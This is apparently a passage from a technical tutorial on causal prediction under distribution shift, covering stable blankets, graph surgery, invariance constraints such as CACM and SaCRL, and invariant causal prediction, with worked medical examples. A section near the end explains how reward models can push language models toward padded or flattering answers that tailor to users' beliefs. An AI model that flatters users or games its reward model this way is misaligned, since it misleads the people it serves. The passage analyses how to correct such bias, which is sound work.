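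### Why the parents of Y pass

In this graph, Y's only parent is X1, and {X1} passes. The full set of parents always passes if E has no arrow into Y and no hidden variable causes both Y and a feature.

If the last arrow on a path to Y points into Y, the variable just before Y is one of its parents. Because that arrow leaves the parent, the parent is not a collider on the path, and conditioning on it blocks the path.

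If the last arrow points out of Y, the path reaches Y through one of its children. The path also starts with an arrow out of E, so it must contain a collider, a variable where two arrows meet head to head. The collider nearest to Y is a descendant of Y. The path could be open only if S contained that collider or one of its descendants, but no parent of Y can be a descendant of Y in an acyclic graph. So this path is blocked too.

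If E does have an arrow into Y, no set of features can pass, because nothing lies between E and Y on that path.

### The stable blanket

Y's parents are a safe choice but often not the best one. In the example, adding the symptom X3 to X1 halves the error at both hospitals. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) shows which effects of Y an analyst can keep.

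The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting Y. If there are no hidden common causes, it consists of Y's parents, Y's children and the other parents of those children. The stable blanket is the smallest such set among the features left after excluding every child of Y that E acts on directly and everything downstream of such a child. It contains Y's parents, Y's remaining children and the other parents of those remaining children.

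Pfister and colleagues prove that the average of Y given the stable blanket is the same in every environment, and that no other set with this property predicts Y with a lower mean squared error. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if E acts on nothing, and only the parents of Y if E acts on every variable except Y. In the worked example, it is {X1, X3}.

Including a child of Y can make it necessary to include the child's other parents. Suppose heart disease, K, also causes breathlessness, X3, and is more common at some hospitals. Conditioning on X3 then opens the path E → K → X3 ← Y, so {X1, X3} no longer separates Y from E. Adding K to the set closes the path again.

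Pfister and colleagues also show when ordinary regression comes close to the stable predictor without a graph. In their toy model, Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + I + noise. All noise variances are 1, and I is a constant that differs between environments. If v is the variance of I across the training environments, least squares on the pooled data puts weight (1 + v)/(2 + v) on X1 and 1/(2 + v) on X2. These weights are 0.5 and 0.5 when v = 0, and 0.9 and 0.1 when v = 8. Pooling very different environments removes most of the reliance on X2, but the remaining weight still harms predictions if I is much larger in a new environment than in any training environment.

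### Hidden common causes

The argument for the parents fails if a hidden variable H causes both Y and one of the features. Suppose poverty, which isn't recorded, pushes people into dustier jobs and also damages their lungs in other ways. The graph then has the edges E → X1, H → X1, H → Y and X1 → Y. Without conditioning on X1, the path E → X1 → Y is open. Conditioning on X1 closes that path but opens E → X1 ← H → Y, because X1 is a collider there. So neither the empty set nor {X1} separates E from Y, even though X1 is a cause of Y and E acts only on X1.

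As a numerical example, let X1 = H + D and Y = X1 + H + U, where H and U have variance 1 and the variance of D depends on the hospital. If D has variance 1 in training, the best predictor from X1 is 1.5 X1, with a mean squared error of 1.5. The weight exceeds the causal effect of 1 because high exposure is also a sign of poverty. At a hospital where D has variance 9, exposure is a much weaker sign of poverty, so the best weight falls to 1.1, with an error of 1.9. The predictor from training has an error of 3.5 at that hospital.

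The predictor "Y = X1", which uses only the causal effect, has an error of 2 at every hospital. It gives the average Y that would result if somebody set X1 to its observed value, which can differ from the average Y among patients who happen to have that value. An analyst can't estimate the predictor's weight on X1 from the training hospital's records alone, because a stronger causal effect combined with a weaker influence of H could produce the same data.

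A hidden variable can also make predictions unstable if it lies between E and Y. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, discuss a model described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015 that predicted death from pneumonia using records of hospitalised patients. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because the hospital had tended to send them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would have classified these patients as low-risk before they received that care. Admission policy is the mechanism that changes, so the graph contains E → intensive care → death. If the data include intensive care, conditioning on it along with asthma and pneumonia gives a stable prediction. If intensive care is not recorded, no measured variable can block this path.

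### Predicting a cause from its effects

In many problems the features are effects of Y, so a rule like "use only the causes" leaves nothing to predict with. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of handwriting in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They assume that the mechanism from cause to effect, P(X given Y), contains no information about how common each cause is, P(Y). So P(Y) can change while P(X given Y) stays the same, as in Cho's COVID-19 example. This is called label shift or prior probability shift.

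In a selection diagram, label shift is an arrow from E into Y, so no set of features passes. A stable predictor in the sense of step 3 doesn't exist, but an analyst who knows the new P(Y) can correct the old predictor with Bayes' rule:

P_new(Y given X) = P(X given Y) · P_new(Y) / P_new(X),

where P_new(X) is the sum of the numerator over all values of Y.

Suppose a disease causes a cough in 60 per cent of patients, and 10 per cent of people without the disease also cough. If 20 per cent of people have the disease, the probability that someone with a cough has it is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 60 per cent. If the prevalence falls to 2 per cent and the cough rates stay the same, the probability falls to 0.012/(0.012 + 0.098), or about 11 per cent.

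The new prevalence may come from a health survey, or from unlabelled cases in the new setting. If a fraction p of people have the disease, a fraction 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) will cough, so if 11 per cent of people cough, p is 2 per cent. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that estimating p from unlabelled cases requires different label distributions to produce different feature distributions. If the sick and the healthy coughed equally often, the share of people who cough would be the same whatever p was.

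It also requires P(X given Y) to stay fixed. Suppose a cold is going round, so that 20 per cent of people without the disease cough, while the prevalence of the disease is still 2 per cent. About 21 per cent of all people then cough, and the same calculation wrongly gives a prevalence of about 22 per cent. From unlabelled coughs alone, we cannot tell whether the disease has become more common or P(X given Y) has changed.

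When the features cause Y and only their distribution changes, P(Y given X) stays the same, so in principle no such correction is needed. A simple model fitted to limited data may still be inaccurate where the training set had few cases.

### Graph surgery

If no set of features passes, an analyst can sometimes remove the unstable mechanism from the calculation instead. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria illustrate this with the diagnosis of lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (K) raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. The records omit smoking, and hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so the graph has an arrow from E to A.

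Conditioning on aspirin opens the path E → A ← K → T. Conditioning on chest pain does too, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. Only the empty set leaves the path blocked, and using no variables would give every patient the same predicted risk.

The joint distribution factors along the graph as P(K) · P(T given K) · P(A given K) · P(C given T and A). Only P(A given K) changes between hospitals. Graph surgery deletes that factor, as if somebody had set each patient's aspirin use to its observed value by decree. Summing over the unrecorded K then leaves

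P(T given C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C given T and A),

where "do(A)" denotes the hypothetical intervention. The training records are enough to estimate both remaining factors, and both are the same at every hospital.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, chest pain affects 80 per cent of those with cancer and 20 per cent of the others, and aspirin halves both figures. For a patient who has no pain and takes no aspirin, the two products are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for cancer and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for no cancer, which gives a risk of about 3 per cent. For a patient who has no pain but takes aspirin, they are 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the risk is about 7 per cent. The predictor accounts for aspirin masking pain but not for the link between aspirin and smoking, which depends on local prescribing habits.

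The general algorithm tries every set of conditioning variables and checks whether the training distribution determines the corresponding interventional distribution. Among the sets that pass this check, it keeps the one that predicts best on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that any predictor the algorithm returns is stable, and that if it fails, no stable predictor of this type exists. The algorithm succeeds whenever some set of features passes the d-separation test, and in some other cases, such as the cancer example. It fails in the poverty example because the effect of X1 on Y cannot be determined.

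It can work even when E acts on T itself. In the cancer graph, it then drops P(T) as well and uses P(C given T and A), rescaled to sum to 1. This treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, so an analyst who knows the new prevalence should use that prevalence instead.

In a simulation of the cancer graph with continuous variables and ten training environments, the surgery predictor's error stayed roughly constant as the prescription policy changed. A method limited to stable feature sets could only predict the average, and its error was higher. Ordinary least squares had lower error than either method near the training environments but much higher error far from them.

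Results on real data were mixed. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using a graph they proposed, and tested on one season at a time over two years. Surgery had the lowest average error of four methods in three of the eight tests. In the test where least squares had its highest error, 47.7, surgery had an error of 54.8. Because nobody knows the true graph for bicycle rentals, we can't tell from these results whether the method or the graph caused the poor results.

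*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* ranks three operations from least to most precise: conditioning, surgery and computing counterfactuals. Conditioning can block paths only by the rules of d-separation, so it may block useful paths too. Surgery removes all arrows into a variable, while computing counterfactuals can remove a single arrow. For example, in a linear model where X affects Z with a known coefficient λ, Z − λX is the part of Z that does not depend on X. Computing counterfactuals requires stronger assumptions about the form of the equations.

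### With only part of the graph

An analyst may not need to know every arrow in the graph to know that a set of variables passes. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) consider a new setting where the analyst observes the features but not Y. They assume faithfulness, that the new setting has no direct effect on Y, and that independences involving Y in the training data also hold in the new setting.

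Their reasoning uses a second change that occurred within the training data. Translated to the dust example, suppose the training records cover several years, and show that:

- lung damage varies with the year;
- given exposure, damage is independent of the year;
- given damage, the test reading is independent of the year.

The year must therefore affect damage through exposure. Exposure and damage have no hidden common cause, because one would have made damage depend on the year given exposure, by the collider argument above. If the test reading caused damage, or shared a hidden cause with it, conditioning on damage would have linked the reading to the year, so neither is the case. The only open path from a new hospital to Y is therefore through exposure, and {exposure} passes. The analyst did not need to find out which of the other variables the new hospital affects.

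Magliacane and colleagues use an automatic theorem prover for such reasoning. Their program ranks the feature sets by training error and uses the first one that the prover can show to be safe. If no set qualifies, the program makes no prediction. In 2017 the method could handle about seven variables on a laptop.

The method gave an answer for 121 of 200 simulated systems with three variables each. It did better than ordinary feature selection when the shift was large, but seemed to do worse when the shift was small, because leaving out features loses information. On measurements from genetically altered mice, it gave no answer in 170 of 1,000 tasks and performed about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. With only about ten mice for each altered gene, the independence tests had little data.

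### Where graphs come from, and what a wrong arrow costs

The graph has to come mainly from subject knowledge, because the data alone generally can't settle it. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that even a missing arrow is an empirical claim. In the worked example, anyone who leaves out E → X3 is claiming that every hospital records breathlessness in the same way.

Software for learning graphs from data generally narrows the choice to an equivalence class of graphs. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest checking how much the chosen predictor varies across the class. In the two-process example with E acting on X2, only the sets without X2 pass if the graph is X1 → Y → X2, and only those with X2 pass if it is X2 → Y → X1, so no set is safe under both graphs.

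Omitting an arrow is more dangerous than adding one, because an extra arrow can only remove d-separations. An analyst who wrongly draws E → X3 will use X1 alone and have an error of 1 instead of 0.5. If the arrow exists but the analyst omits it, and hospital B's questionnaire gives X3 = 2Y + W, the predictor from X1 and X3 has an error of 1.25 at B, which is worse than using X1 alone. A larger change in the questionnaire would increase the error further.

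Mistaking a direct cause for a hidden common cause can reverse the advice on which variables to use. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies diagnosing a disease Y from a measurement X, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), when the records also include a patient characteristic V, such as age. Both V and Y affect X, and the distribution of V shifts with the environment E. If V causes Y, then {X, V} passes and {X} fails. If V and Y share a hidden cause, conditioning on either V or X opens a path from E to Y, so only the empty set passes.

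Their simulation computed the predictors with and without V from exact formulas, so fitting errors did not affect the comparison between those two. In one scenario, V caused Y, and high values of X indicated disease when V was 0 but health when V was 1. In training, V was 1 for 40 per cent of patients. The predictor that used both X and V lost no performance when this proportion shifted. The predictor that used only X did worse than random guessing once V was 1 for more than 80 per cent of patients. A method that trains a predictor to be invariant to V was not robust either, because it removed information that the predictor needed. In another scenario in which V caused Y, all the predictors performed about equally well throughout.

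When V and Y were linked only by a hidden cause, neither the predictor with V nor the one without it was robust, and which did better depended on the parameters. The invariance method, which was designed for this graph, was slightly more robust than the predictor that used X alone.

A sample of V and Y from the new setting can help tell the two graphs apart. If V causes Y and only the distribution of V has changed, the disease rate at each value of V stays the same, but the overall rate can change. If V and Y instead share a hidden common cause, the overall rate stays the same, but the rate at each value of V can change.

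Blaas and colleagues made this check on the test set of a public collection of ECG recordings, using age as V. They drew subsets in which the share of recordings from patients over 74 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent. The rate of each diagnosis within each age group stayed roughly constant, as expected, since they had created the shift by selecting patients by age. Including age in the model was safe according to the correct graph, but on this dataset it brought only small gains that were not consistent across the four diagnoses.

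## Choosing a constraint for learned features in images and text

The methods in the previous section select from measured variables, which images and text don't provide. The same pixel may show an animal in one picture and grass in the next, so deleting a fixed set of pixels can't remove the background. Similarly, one word can both express a writer's opinion and give a clue to who the writer is.

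Designers therefore let a neural network turn the raw input X into a representation φ(X), a list of numbers from which a simple classifier predicts Y. To keep unstable information out of φ(X), they add a penalty to the training loss:

prediction loss + λ · (how far φ(X) is from satisfying a chosen independence),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the causal features satisfy an independence and φ(X) does not, then φ(X) must contain something else. But a designer who chooses the wrong independence will penalise the network for detecting the causal features.

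### Three constraints

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace many popular methods back to three constraints, where E is the environment:

- φ(X) is independent of E. DANN trains a second network to guess the environment from φ(X), and trains φ to make those guesses fail.
- φ(X) is independent of E given Y. C-MMD compares the distribution of φ(X) between environments separately for each label. Its measure of difference, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the averages of many functions of φ(X) at once.
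- Y is independent of E given φ(X). IRM, the subject of a later section, aims at this one.

Three medical examples show that these constraints are not interchangeable. The first two come from earlier sections. In the dust exposure example, the distribution of exposure differs between hospitals, and in the cough example, the prevalence of the disease differs. In the third example, half the patients at each hospital have dust deposits that show up on a scan. Patients are ill if they have deposits, an unrecorded infection, or both. The infection is independent of the deposits and affects half the patients at one hospital and a tenth at the other.

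| Feature | Independent of E | Independent of E given Y | Y independent of E given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust exposure | No | No | Yes |
| Cough | No | Yes | No |
| Dust deposits | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, deposits are equally common at both hospitals. But among ill patients, 67 per cent have deposits at the first hospital and 91 per cent at the second, and among patients without deposits, 50 per cent are ill at the first and 10 per cent at the second. Each feature satisfies exactly one constraint, and a strong penalty for violating either of the other two would push the network to discard that feature.

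The first constraint also limits accuracy whenever the label is more common in one environment. Suppose a classifier flags sick patients, and 20 per cent of patients are sick at one hospital and 2 per cent at another. If φ(X) has the same distribution at both, the classifier must flag the same share of patients as sick at both. Its error rates at the two hospitals then add up to at least 18 percentage points, however good the images are.

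### Four ways an attribute can accompany the label

Kaur and colleagues assume that each training image comes with recorded attributes A, such as its background, the lighting or the hospital. Once deployed, the classifier sees only the image. In their canonical graph, hidden causal features Xc cause Y, and Xc and A together produce the image. The attributes do not cause Y, but they may be associated with Y in four ways.

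In an independent shift, the attribute is independent of the label, and only the attribute's distribution changes. Kaur and colleagues classify differences in how hospitals stain tissue slides as independent shifts. In a causal shift, the label causes the attribute. In Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, the designers pasted most waterbirds onto pictures of water and most landbirds onto pictures of land, so the background depended on the label. In a confounded shift, the attribute and the label share a hidden cause. In a selected shift, inclusion in the dataset depends on both the attribute and the label. For example, an archive might keep all scans of ill patients but keep scans of healthy patients only if they come from the new machine.

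Applying d-separation to each graph shows which independence Xc satisfies. The last column of the table gives the result if the arrow between Xc and Y is reversed, so that the label produces the features.

| Shift | Constraint if Xc causes Y | Constraint if Y causes Xc |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | φ(X) independent of A, with or without Y given | The same |
| Causal | φ(X) independent of A given Y | The same |
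| Confounded | φ(X) independent of A, but not given Y | φ(X) independent of A given Y |
| Selected | φ(X) independent of A given Y | The same |

The coloured digits from the two-process example show a causal shift. Shape and colour tend to agree because both tend to match the label. A penalty on all dependence between φ(X) and colour would therefore discourage the network from detecting shape. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are independent, so the conditional penalty doesn't have this effect.

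The opposite problem arises with the dust deposits if staff scan infected patients lying down and everyone else upright. Position is then a confounded attribute, because infection causes both position and illness. At the hospital where half the patients have the infection, deposits are equally common among those lying down and those upright. But among ill patients, everyone scanned upright has deposits, because without the infection only deposits could have made them ill. Only half of the ill patients scanned lying down have them. Requiring independence from position given Y would therefore penalise the network for detecting the deposits.

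Kaur and colleagues prove that these constraints are necessary. If a predictor violates an independence that Xc satisfies, it must depend on A, because the image comes only from Xc and A. Its error therefore changes under some shift in the relation between A and Y. For selected shifts, the proof needs a further condition, for example that Xc fully determines Y, because selecting cases by their label can otherwise change the distribution of Y given Xc.

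Their Theorem 3.1, which follows from comparing the rows, states that when Xc causes Y, no single constraint is valid for all four shifts, even with only one attribute. Any method that always uses the same constraint will therefore fail on some dataset. This may explain why earlier benchmark studies found no method that did well on every kind of shift.

Under the theorem, which constraints are valid depends on the direction of the arrow between Xc and Y. In the last column, independence given Y is valid in every row, so an analyst who knows that the label produced the features, as when a disease produces an image, can use that constraint without knowing which of the four shifts applies. If the features produced the label, the analyst must at least know whether the attribute is confounded.

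The environment may also be correlated with Xc, as when more women visit one hospital than another. Then only the versions of these constraints that also condition on E remain valid, so the comparison must be made within each environment.

### Why the shift type needs outside knowledge

A statistical test can show whether an attribute is independent of the label. The other three types are harder to tell apart. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure for a special case, in which the environment is unrelated to Xc, the analyst observes every attribute, and all the attributes associated with the label are of the same type:

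1. If Y is independent of E given A, the shift is selected.
2. Otherwise, if X is independent of E given A and Y, the shift is causal.
3. Otherwise, it is confounded.

In the general graph, where E and Xc may be correlated, they state that the three types cannot be distinguished from the observed data and that someone has to supply the type by hand. When E and Xc are correlated, E is connected through Xc to both Y and the image, so steps 1 and 2 both find a dependence whatever the type. An analyst who applied the procedure anyway would classify every such attribute as confounded.

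Kaur and colleagues argue that people usually know the type even when they don't know the whole graph. That is true of Waterbirds, because its designers chose the backgrounds. It is less clear for CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The attribute there is the demographic group a comment mentions. Kaur and colleagues expect it to be confounded, but a writer who sets out to insult a group will usually mention it, which would make the attribute causal and reverse the advice about conditioning on Y. Informed people could disagree about this, and in the general graph they couldn't use the data to resolve the disagreement.

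### What the right constraint gained

Their algorithm, CACM (causally adaptive constraint minimization), first derives the valid independences from the shift types, or from a full causal graph if the user has one. It then trains the network with an MMD penalty for each independence. Kaur and colleagues compared it with ERM and 14 other methods on three image collections: handwritten digits, photographs of toys (small NORB) and Waterbirds. On each collection, they tested one attribute alone and then two together.

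| Task | ERM | Best of the 14 others | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour (causal) | 30.9% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation (independent) | 61.9% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: both | 25.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting (causal) | 65.5% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: camera angle (independent) | 78.6% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: both | 64.0% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds: background (causal), worst group | 66.0% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
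| Waterbirds: background and weather, worst group | 37.0% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

These results date from 2022, and the networks were small by current standards. CACM's advantage is large for the causal attributes and close to zero for the independent ones. Since the digits task has two classes, an accuracy of 54.1 per cent is only about four points better than guessing. The maximum accuracy on the colour task is 75 per cent, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.

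The methods that make φ(X) independent of E were unlikely to succeed on the colour task. Red and green each make up half of the images in both training environments, so a representation that contains only colour already satisfies this constraint. C-MMD, which conditions on the label, did no better (29.4 per cent), probably because the rate at which colour matches the label differs by only ten points between environments. CACM compares red and green images directly, which gives it a much stronger signal.

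CACM can do this because it receives the colour of each training image, while the other methods received only the images and the environment. The single-attribute Waterbirds task is a fairer comparison because all methods had the same information, and CACM still led by six points. Kaur and colleagues also let the other methods use the attribute to define environments in a synthetic dataset. The best of them reached 75.0 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for CACM. They chose the settings for every method using data resembling the test set, which a real user might not have, so all these accuracies are probably optimistic.

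To isolate the effect of the constraint, they trained the same network on the toys with four different penalties for dependence on lighting.

| φ(X) made independent of lighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without conditioning | 72.7% |
| Given the environment | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label and the environment | 85.4% |

The last constraint is the valid one. The one above it would also be valid if every environment contained the same toys, but the toys differed between environments, so E and Xc were correlated. With the digits, whose environments draw from the same distribution, the two constraints gave 69.7 and 70.4 per cent. A designer could therefore correctly identify lighting as a causal attribute and still lose almost six points by overlooking how the toys were divided between environments.

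When Kaur and colleagues wrongly conditioned only on the environment, accuracy fell below 40 per cent as they increased λ. Under the valid constraint, accuracy hardly changed as λ increased. In the two-attribute task, swapping the roles of lighting and camera angle reduced accuracy from 69.6 to 65.1 per cent.

### Satisfying a constraint is not enough

Kaur and colleagues point out that their constraints are necessary but not sufficient. For example, CACM can't remove the influence of a spurious attribute that nobody recorded. A representation that gives the same output for every image also satisfies all the constraints, and only the prediction loss penalizes it.

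The balance between loss and penalty can go wrong even when a good solution exists. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, make φ(X) independent of a domain D. In their synthetic test, Y and D are independent fair coin tosses, and the network sees three features:

G1 = Y + noise,
G2 = 2Y + 2D + noise,
G3 = D + noise,

where each noise term is Gaussian with variance 1. With the strongest penalty, a classifier could no longer guess D from the representation, but accuracy on Y was only 54.2 per cent. Chevalley and colleagues attribute this loss to a strong correlation between Y and D, but in their equations the two are independent.

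The constraint can be met without such a loss. D cancels out in G2 − 2G3, leaving 2Y plus noise. Adding 0.4 times this to G1 gives G1 + 0.4 G2 − 0.8 G3, which equals 1.8Y plus noise of variance 1.8. This combination is independent of D and predicts Y correctly about 75 per cent of the time. The penalised training did not find this solution, so a drop in accuracy under a penalty doesn't prove that the discarded information was spurious or that invariance requires such a large drop.

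### Counterfactual invariance

The constraints above concern distributions, but designers often want a stronger requirement. For example, a program that judges the quality of a job application should give the same score if only the applicant's name were different. Kaur and colleagues build on 2021 work by Veitch and colleagues, who call this requirement counterfactual invariance. If X(z) is the text that would have existed had the attribute Z been z, then a predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

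Ordinary data cannot verify that a predictor is counterfactually invariant, because each text exists in only one version. They can only show that it is not, by violating an independence that counterfactual invariance implies. Let X⊥ be the part of the text that Z does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor uses only X⊥, so it satisfies every independence that X⊥ satisfies, and these independences depend on the causal direction.

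Suppose Y and Z share a hidden cause. If Y produces the text, as when a customer's opinion of a product determines what the review says, the path from X⊥ to Z is X⊥ ← Y ← hidden cause → Z. Conditioning on Y blocks this path, so f(X) must be independent of Z given Y. If the text produces Y, as when readers vote on whether the review was helpful, the path is X⊥ → Y ← hidden cause → Z. Y is then a collider, which blocks the path unless we condition on it, so f(X) must be independent of Z without conditioning on Y. The right constraint for the same reviews therefore depends on whether the task is to predict the writer's rating or the readers' votes.

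A predictor can pass the right independence test without being counterfactually invariant. Suppose a text reveals Z and another feature W, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let the predictor f equal 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Whatever Z is, f equals 1 half the time, so f is independent of Z. But changing Z in any text while holding W fixed changes the prediction. A designer who can edit only Z in a text can check directly whether the prediction changes.

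### Can the data choose the constraint?

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026), Behnam and Wang claimed that their method, SaCRL, removes the need to choose a constraint by hand. It covers three possible graphs and pairs each with one of the three constraints. The graphs correspond to the three features in this section's first table: the cough (the label produces the feature), dust exposure (the environment changes the distribution of a cause) and dust deposits (the environment acts on a hidden cause of the label).

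Behnam and Wang argue that a representation can satisfy the right constraint and still predict well, but must lose predictive information to satisfy a wrong one. During training, SaCRL measures the violations V1, V2 and V3 of the three constraints and gives constraint k a weight proportional to exp(−βVk). For example, with β = 50 and violations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09, the first constraint gets about 87 per cent of the weight. After training, SaCRL reports the constraint with the smallest violation as the identified structure.

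This is consistent with Kaur and colleagues, because Behnam and Wang assume much of what the manual input would have supplied. They assume that the true graph is one of their three, that the environment acts only through hidden confounders, and that faithfulness holds. They also assume that the training environments differ in the distribution of X, of X given Y and of Y given X. These assumptions concern the data-generating process and can be only partly checked against the data.

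When the assumptions hold, the selection works fairly well. On synthetic data from the three graphs, it was correct at least 95 per cent of the time with three environments and 5,000 samples. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it was correct in 75 to 95 per cent of runs.

The result on Colored MNIST is much weaker. In this version the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour again matches the label in only 10 per cent of the test images.

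| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% |
| IRM | 21.3% |
| CIRCE (φ(X) independent of E given Y) | 10.3% |
| SaCRL | 45.2% |

SaCRL has the highest accuracy here, but the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, and random guessing would get about 50 per cent. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy on the test environment. They trained on two environments, although they describe identification with two as unstable. On synthetic data, identification was correct 71.5 per cent of the time with two environments and 89 per cent with three.

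Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL selected the anticausal graph, which they consider the true one, in 92 per cent of runs. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that results are averages over five seeds, since five runs can only give multiples of 20 per cent. More importantly, this dataset can't test the selection. The digits have the same distribution in both training environments, and so does the label given the digit. The shape of the digit therefore satisfies all three constraints, because it is independent of E, it is independent of E given Y, and Y is independent of E given the shape. IRM's poor score is not evidence that it used the wrong constraint, and CIRCE, which used the one Behnam and Wang consider correct, did worst.

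On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, the selected graph depended on which style Behnam and Wang held out for testing. Their method selected the anticausal graph when they held out paintings or sketches, and the graph with a causal feature when they held out photographs or cartoons. They take this as a sign that the selection responds to the data, but it is hard to see why the causal relation between a dog and its label should depend on whether sketches are in the training set. In all four cases their own test rejected the hypothesis that the selected constraint held exactly, and they describe the selected graph as the closest of the three, not as identified.

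When all methods used the same fixed image network, SaCRL was 2.1 points more accurate than ERM on PACS, and 4.4 and 3.1 points more accurate on two similar benchmarks. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network, with photographs held out, SaCRL scored 95.0 per cent and ERM 95.1. The gains on the other benchmarks may be real, but they don't show that SaCRL found the right causal structure.

The test meant to detect when none of the graphs fits can also miss such cases. Behnam and Wang simulated a feedback loop in which X and Y influence each other, which none of the three graphs allows. The test usually detected the misfit when one direction was stronger. When the two were equally strong, which is the case furthest from any of the candidate graphs, the average p-value was 0.18, so the test typically missed the misfit.

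### Reward models that favour length or flattery

Developers often train a language model to write answers that score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If length or flattery raises the predicted rating, the language model learns to write long or flattering answers.

A small linear model shows what a constraint on length would do. Suppose an answer's true quality is Q = K + bL, where L is its length, b is the real effect of length on quality, and K is the part of quality unrelated to length. K and L are independent and have variance 1. Raters also like long answers for their own sake, so their ratings are Q + (1 − b)L + noise, which equals K + L + noise for any b. A reward model fitted to these ratings predicts K + L. If a penalty makes its score independent of length, for example by matching the distribution of scores between short and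 long answers, it predicts K.

| Real effect of length on quality, b | Error of K + L as a measure of Q | Error of K as a measure of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The constraint is right if length has no effect on quality and wrong if raters prefer long answers only because those answers are better. In the intermediate case, it replaces a bias towards long answers with a bias against them. The ratings are the same in every row, so the developer can't tell from them which row applies. Length is a direct cause of the rating in the first two rows. A model that used only causes of the recorded label would therefore still have the bias, because the label differs from what the developer wants to predict.

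Splitting length into its parts can help. Suppose L = S + P, where S is the length of useful steps and P is padding. S and P are independent, and each has variance 0.5. Let Q = K + S, while the ratings are still K + L + noise. A reward model without a constraint predicts K + S + P and has an error of 0.5. A reward model whose score is independent of total length predicts K and also has an error of 0.5, because it leaves out the useful steps along with the padding.

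The developer could instead train the reward model on edited pairs of answers. In some pairs, the edit adds padding, and the model learns to give both versions the same score. In others, the edit removes a necessary step, and the model learns to lower the score. This makes the model counterfactually invariant to padding but not to substance, so it would predict K + S, with no error. The result depends on how well the editor, whether a person or another language model, distinguishes padding from substance. If the editor treats a worked step as padding, the reward model learns to give that step no credit.

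The source of the answers matters too. Suppose the training data combine answers from a strong, wordy language model and a weak, terse one. K and L are then correlated, even if length has no effect on quality, and a penalty on all dependence between score and length would penalise the reward model for recognising good content. If quality and length are unrelated within each language model's answers, the developer can apply the penalty separately to each set. Kaur and colleagues needed the same correction when the environments contained different toys.

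Behnam and Wang cite evidence that language models flatter users by tailoring answers to users' stated beliefs. Suppose users ask yes-or-no questions, state their own opinion, and are right 80 per cent of the time. For each question, the reward model scores one answer that agrees with the user and one that disagrees. The agreeing answer is correct 80 per cent of the time, so even a perfect judge of correctness would usually prefer it. Requiring the score to be independent of agreement would rule out this judge.

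Requiring a reward model's score to be independent of agreement with the user, given correctness, works only if somebody other than the user supplies the correct answers. If the label is the user's approval, and users approve exactly the answers that agree with them, then agreement doesn't vary among answers with the same label. A reward model that scores only agreement therefore satisfies the constraint.

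## Finding causal variables by comparing labelled environments

An analyst who lacks a reliable causal graph can replace much of it with labels that record which hospital, year or experiment each row of data came from. Y's parents form an invariant set as long as nothing acts on Y's own mechanism. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), proposed by Peters and colleagues, therefore searches for invariant sets and keeps the variables that all of them share.

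### Test every set, then intersect

The procedure has three steps:

1. List every subset S of the measured variables, including the empty set.
2. For each S, test whether the distribution of Y given S is the same in all environments, at a significance level α such as 5 per cent.
3. Output the variables that belong to every set the test did not reject.

In the dust example, exposure X1 has variance s², lung damage is Y = X1 + U, and the breathing test reads X2 = cY + V, where U and V have variance 1. Hospital A has s² = 1 and c = 1, and hospital B has s² = 4 and c = 0.5. If all variables are Gaussian, the regression coefficients and residual variance fully describe the distribution of Y given S. With unlimited data, these coefficients and variances are as follows.

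| Set | Coefficients at A | Coefficients at B | Residual variance at A | Residual variance at B | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | No |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 0.667 | 1.111 | 0.667 | 2.222 | No |
| X1, X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | No |

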